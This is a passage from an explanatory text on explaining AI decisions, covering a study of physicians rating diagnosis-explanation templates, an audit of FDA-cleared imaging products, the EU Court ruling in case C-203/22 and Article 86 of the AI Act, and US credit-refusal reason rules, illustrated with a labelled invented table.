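| Counterfactual | If feature 1 were A and feature 2 were B, Y would be most likely. If feature 3 were C and feature 4 were D, Z would be. |
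| Ruled-out diagnoses | Because feature 1 is A and feature 2 is B, Y is unlikely. Because feature 3 is C and feature 4 is D, Z is unlikely. |

These arguments consist only of premises and a conclusion, without the networks of attack and support described earlier. If medical experts did not consider LIME's two highest-scoring features relevant to the diagnosis, the researchers replaced them with lower-scoring features that the experts did consider relevant. This made the arguments less faithful to the model. A doctor would find them more sensible, but would not discover that the model had relied on something irrelevant.

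Each physician read ten real cases, made a diagnosis, explained it in their own words, and then rated all three arguments from 1 to 5. The supporting-features argument scored highest on comprehensibility and plausibility, though all three had median comprehensibility scores above 3. Completeness ratings were moderate for supporting features and rather low for the other two, which surprised the researchers because those two also cover the alternative diagnoses. For all three arguments, most physicians gave low ratings to the statement that they would use a similar explanation with a colleague.

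These ratings are harder to interpret because the physicians often ruled out other diagnoses in their own explanations but disliked the template that did so. Ruling out diagnoses was their second most common approach, after calling the case typical of a diagnosis and ahead of listing symptoms. Many combined two of these approaches. Liedeker and colleagues think the templates were not specific enough to the case. A doctor might write that a seizure began in a way typical of one part of the brain and that a recording of brain activity confirmed it, which two feature values cannot convey.

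In follow-up interviews, physicians gave other reasons for their reluctance. Nobody had told them how reliable the explanations were or how certain the model was. They also disliked getting the same arguments for every case, and thought ambiguous cases and less experienced doctors needed more detail. Some wanted graphics or statistics about similar patients, while others feared more information would overwhelm them.

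The interviews are probably more informative than the ratings. The ratings came from only eight people, and the supporting-features argument was also the shortest. The physicians also hardly needed help. All of them made the correct diagnosis in eight of the ten cases, and their average certainty was 4.13 out of 5. Someone who already knows the answer may prefer the most direct argument for it. The study could not show which argument would help a doctor who was unsure or whom the model had misled.

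### What marketed medical products display

Doctors can only use the explanations that products contain. McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024), in *The clinician-AI interface*, checked the regulatory summaries of 104 AI products for interpreting medical images, all cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between January 2016 and October 2023.

The products most often gave no explanation. The next most common approach was a mark or heat map showing the location of a finding. Five products described a finding in words, such as "round", five gave measurements such as its size, one showed similar images from its training data, and none offered a counterfactual.

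The main reason is that 59% of the products were for triage. These products flag urgent scans so that a doctor reads them sooner, and they do not mark the image. The lack of an explanation matters less for a flag than for a recommended diagnosis, provided the doctor then reads the scan independently.

McNamara and colleagues also define explanation broadly. For a product that detects possible tumours, they count the box drawn around each one as an explanation, even though the box shows only what the product detected and gives no reason for it. Under a stricter definition, even fewer products would provide explanations.

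The audit covers only image-reading products and stops in 2023, so it leaves out newer software that drafts reports with a language model. The experiments with doctors described earlier mostly tested explanations that few of the audited products offered.

### What European law gives people affected by a decision

People who are refused a loan or a contract rarely choose the system that assessed them, so the explanation they receive depends largely on the law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years it was unclear what that meant a company had to provide.

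On 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 on a customer's request that the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria explain how its automated assessment had rated her as a poor risk. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused her a €10-a-month contract because of that rating.

The Court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. If the agency believed the information contained trade secrets, it had to submit them to a court or data protection authority, which would weigh the agency's interests against hers.

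The ruling does not prescribe a format, but the Court suggested that it could be sufficient to tell a person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. For example, a lender could write, "With no missed payments in the past year, you would have qualified." This is a counterfactual, which the epilepsy specialists rated below supporting features. The Court's suggestion is compatible with their ratings because a doctor wants to know what is wrong with the patient as she is, whereas a customer may want to know whether she can change the outcome or whether the agency used a wrong figure.

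The word "actually" matters for surrogate models and chatbot-written explanations because both may describe principles the company never applied. On a natural reading of the judgment, intelligible wording would not make up for that. The judges decided what the customer was entitled to, but they had no evidence on whether people understand one kind of explanation better than another.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions a person makes using an AI system's output. It applies to most of the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, recruitment and access to education. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that someone considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations". These must cover the role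 of the AI system and the main elements of the decision.

A rejected job applicant could therefore ask whether software only sorted the applications or produced a score that the recruiter followed. A chart of feature scores would not answer that question. The article is less useful to patients, because most diagnostic software counts as high-risk under the medical device rules, not under Annex III.

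Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that define and govern high-risk systems. The right in Article 86 depends on a system being high-risk, so anyone relying on it needs to check the amended Act for the date that now applies.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since long before modern AI. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score or did not meet the lender's internal standards is not enough.

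Applicants usually receive a short list of phrases, such as "length of employment" or "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". The official commentary on the regulation says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and that a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. An applicant who reads "length of employment" may guess that more time in the job would have helped, but does not learn how much more or whether it would have been enough.

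Behind this list is a feature attribution, and the choice of baseline affects it, as it does in a SHAP or occlusion chart. For scoring systems, the commentary accepts two comparisons. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just qualified, or furthest below the average of all applicants. With invented numbers, the two can disagree:

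| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just qualified | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 25 | 35 |
| Length of employment | 10 | 18 | 20 |

Compared with people who just qualified, the applicant falls short by 8 points on employment and 5 on income, so employment is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, the shortfall is 15 points on income and 10 on employment, so income is the main reason. Either answer is acceptable, and the lender does not have to tell the applicant which comparison it used. With a longer list of factors, the choice of comparison could also determine which ones appear in the letter.

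The American rule therefore entitles applicants to reasons for a decision, but not to be told what would change it. An applicant can use those reasons to spot an error, such as the wrong starting date for a job. For someone whose records are correct, a counterfactual of the kind the European Court described would usually be more useful, provided the lender calculates it from the model that made the decision.
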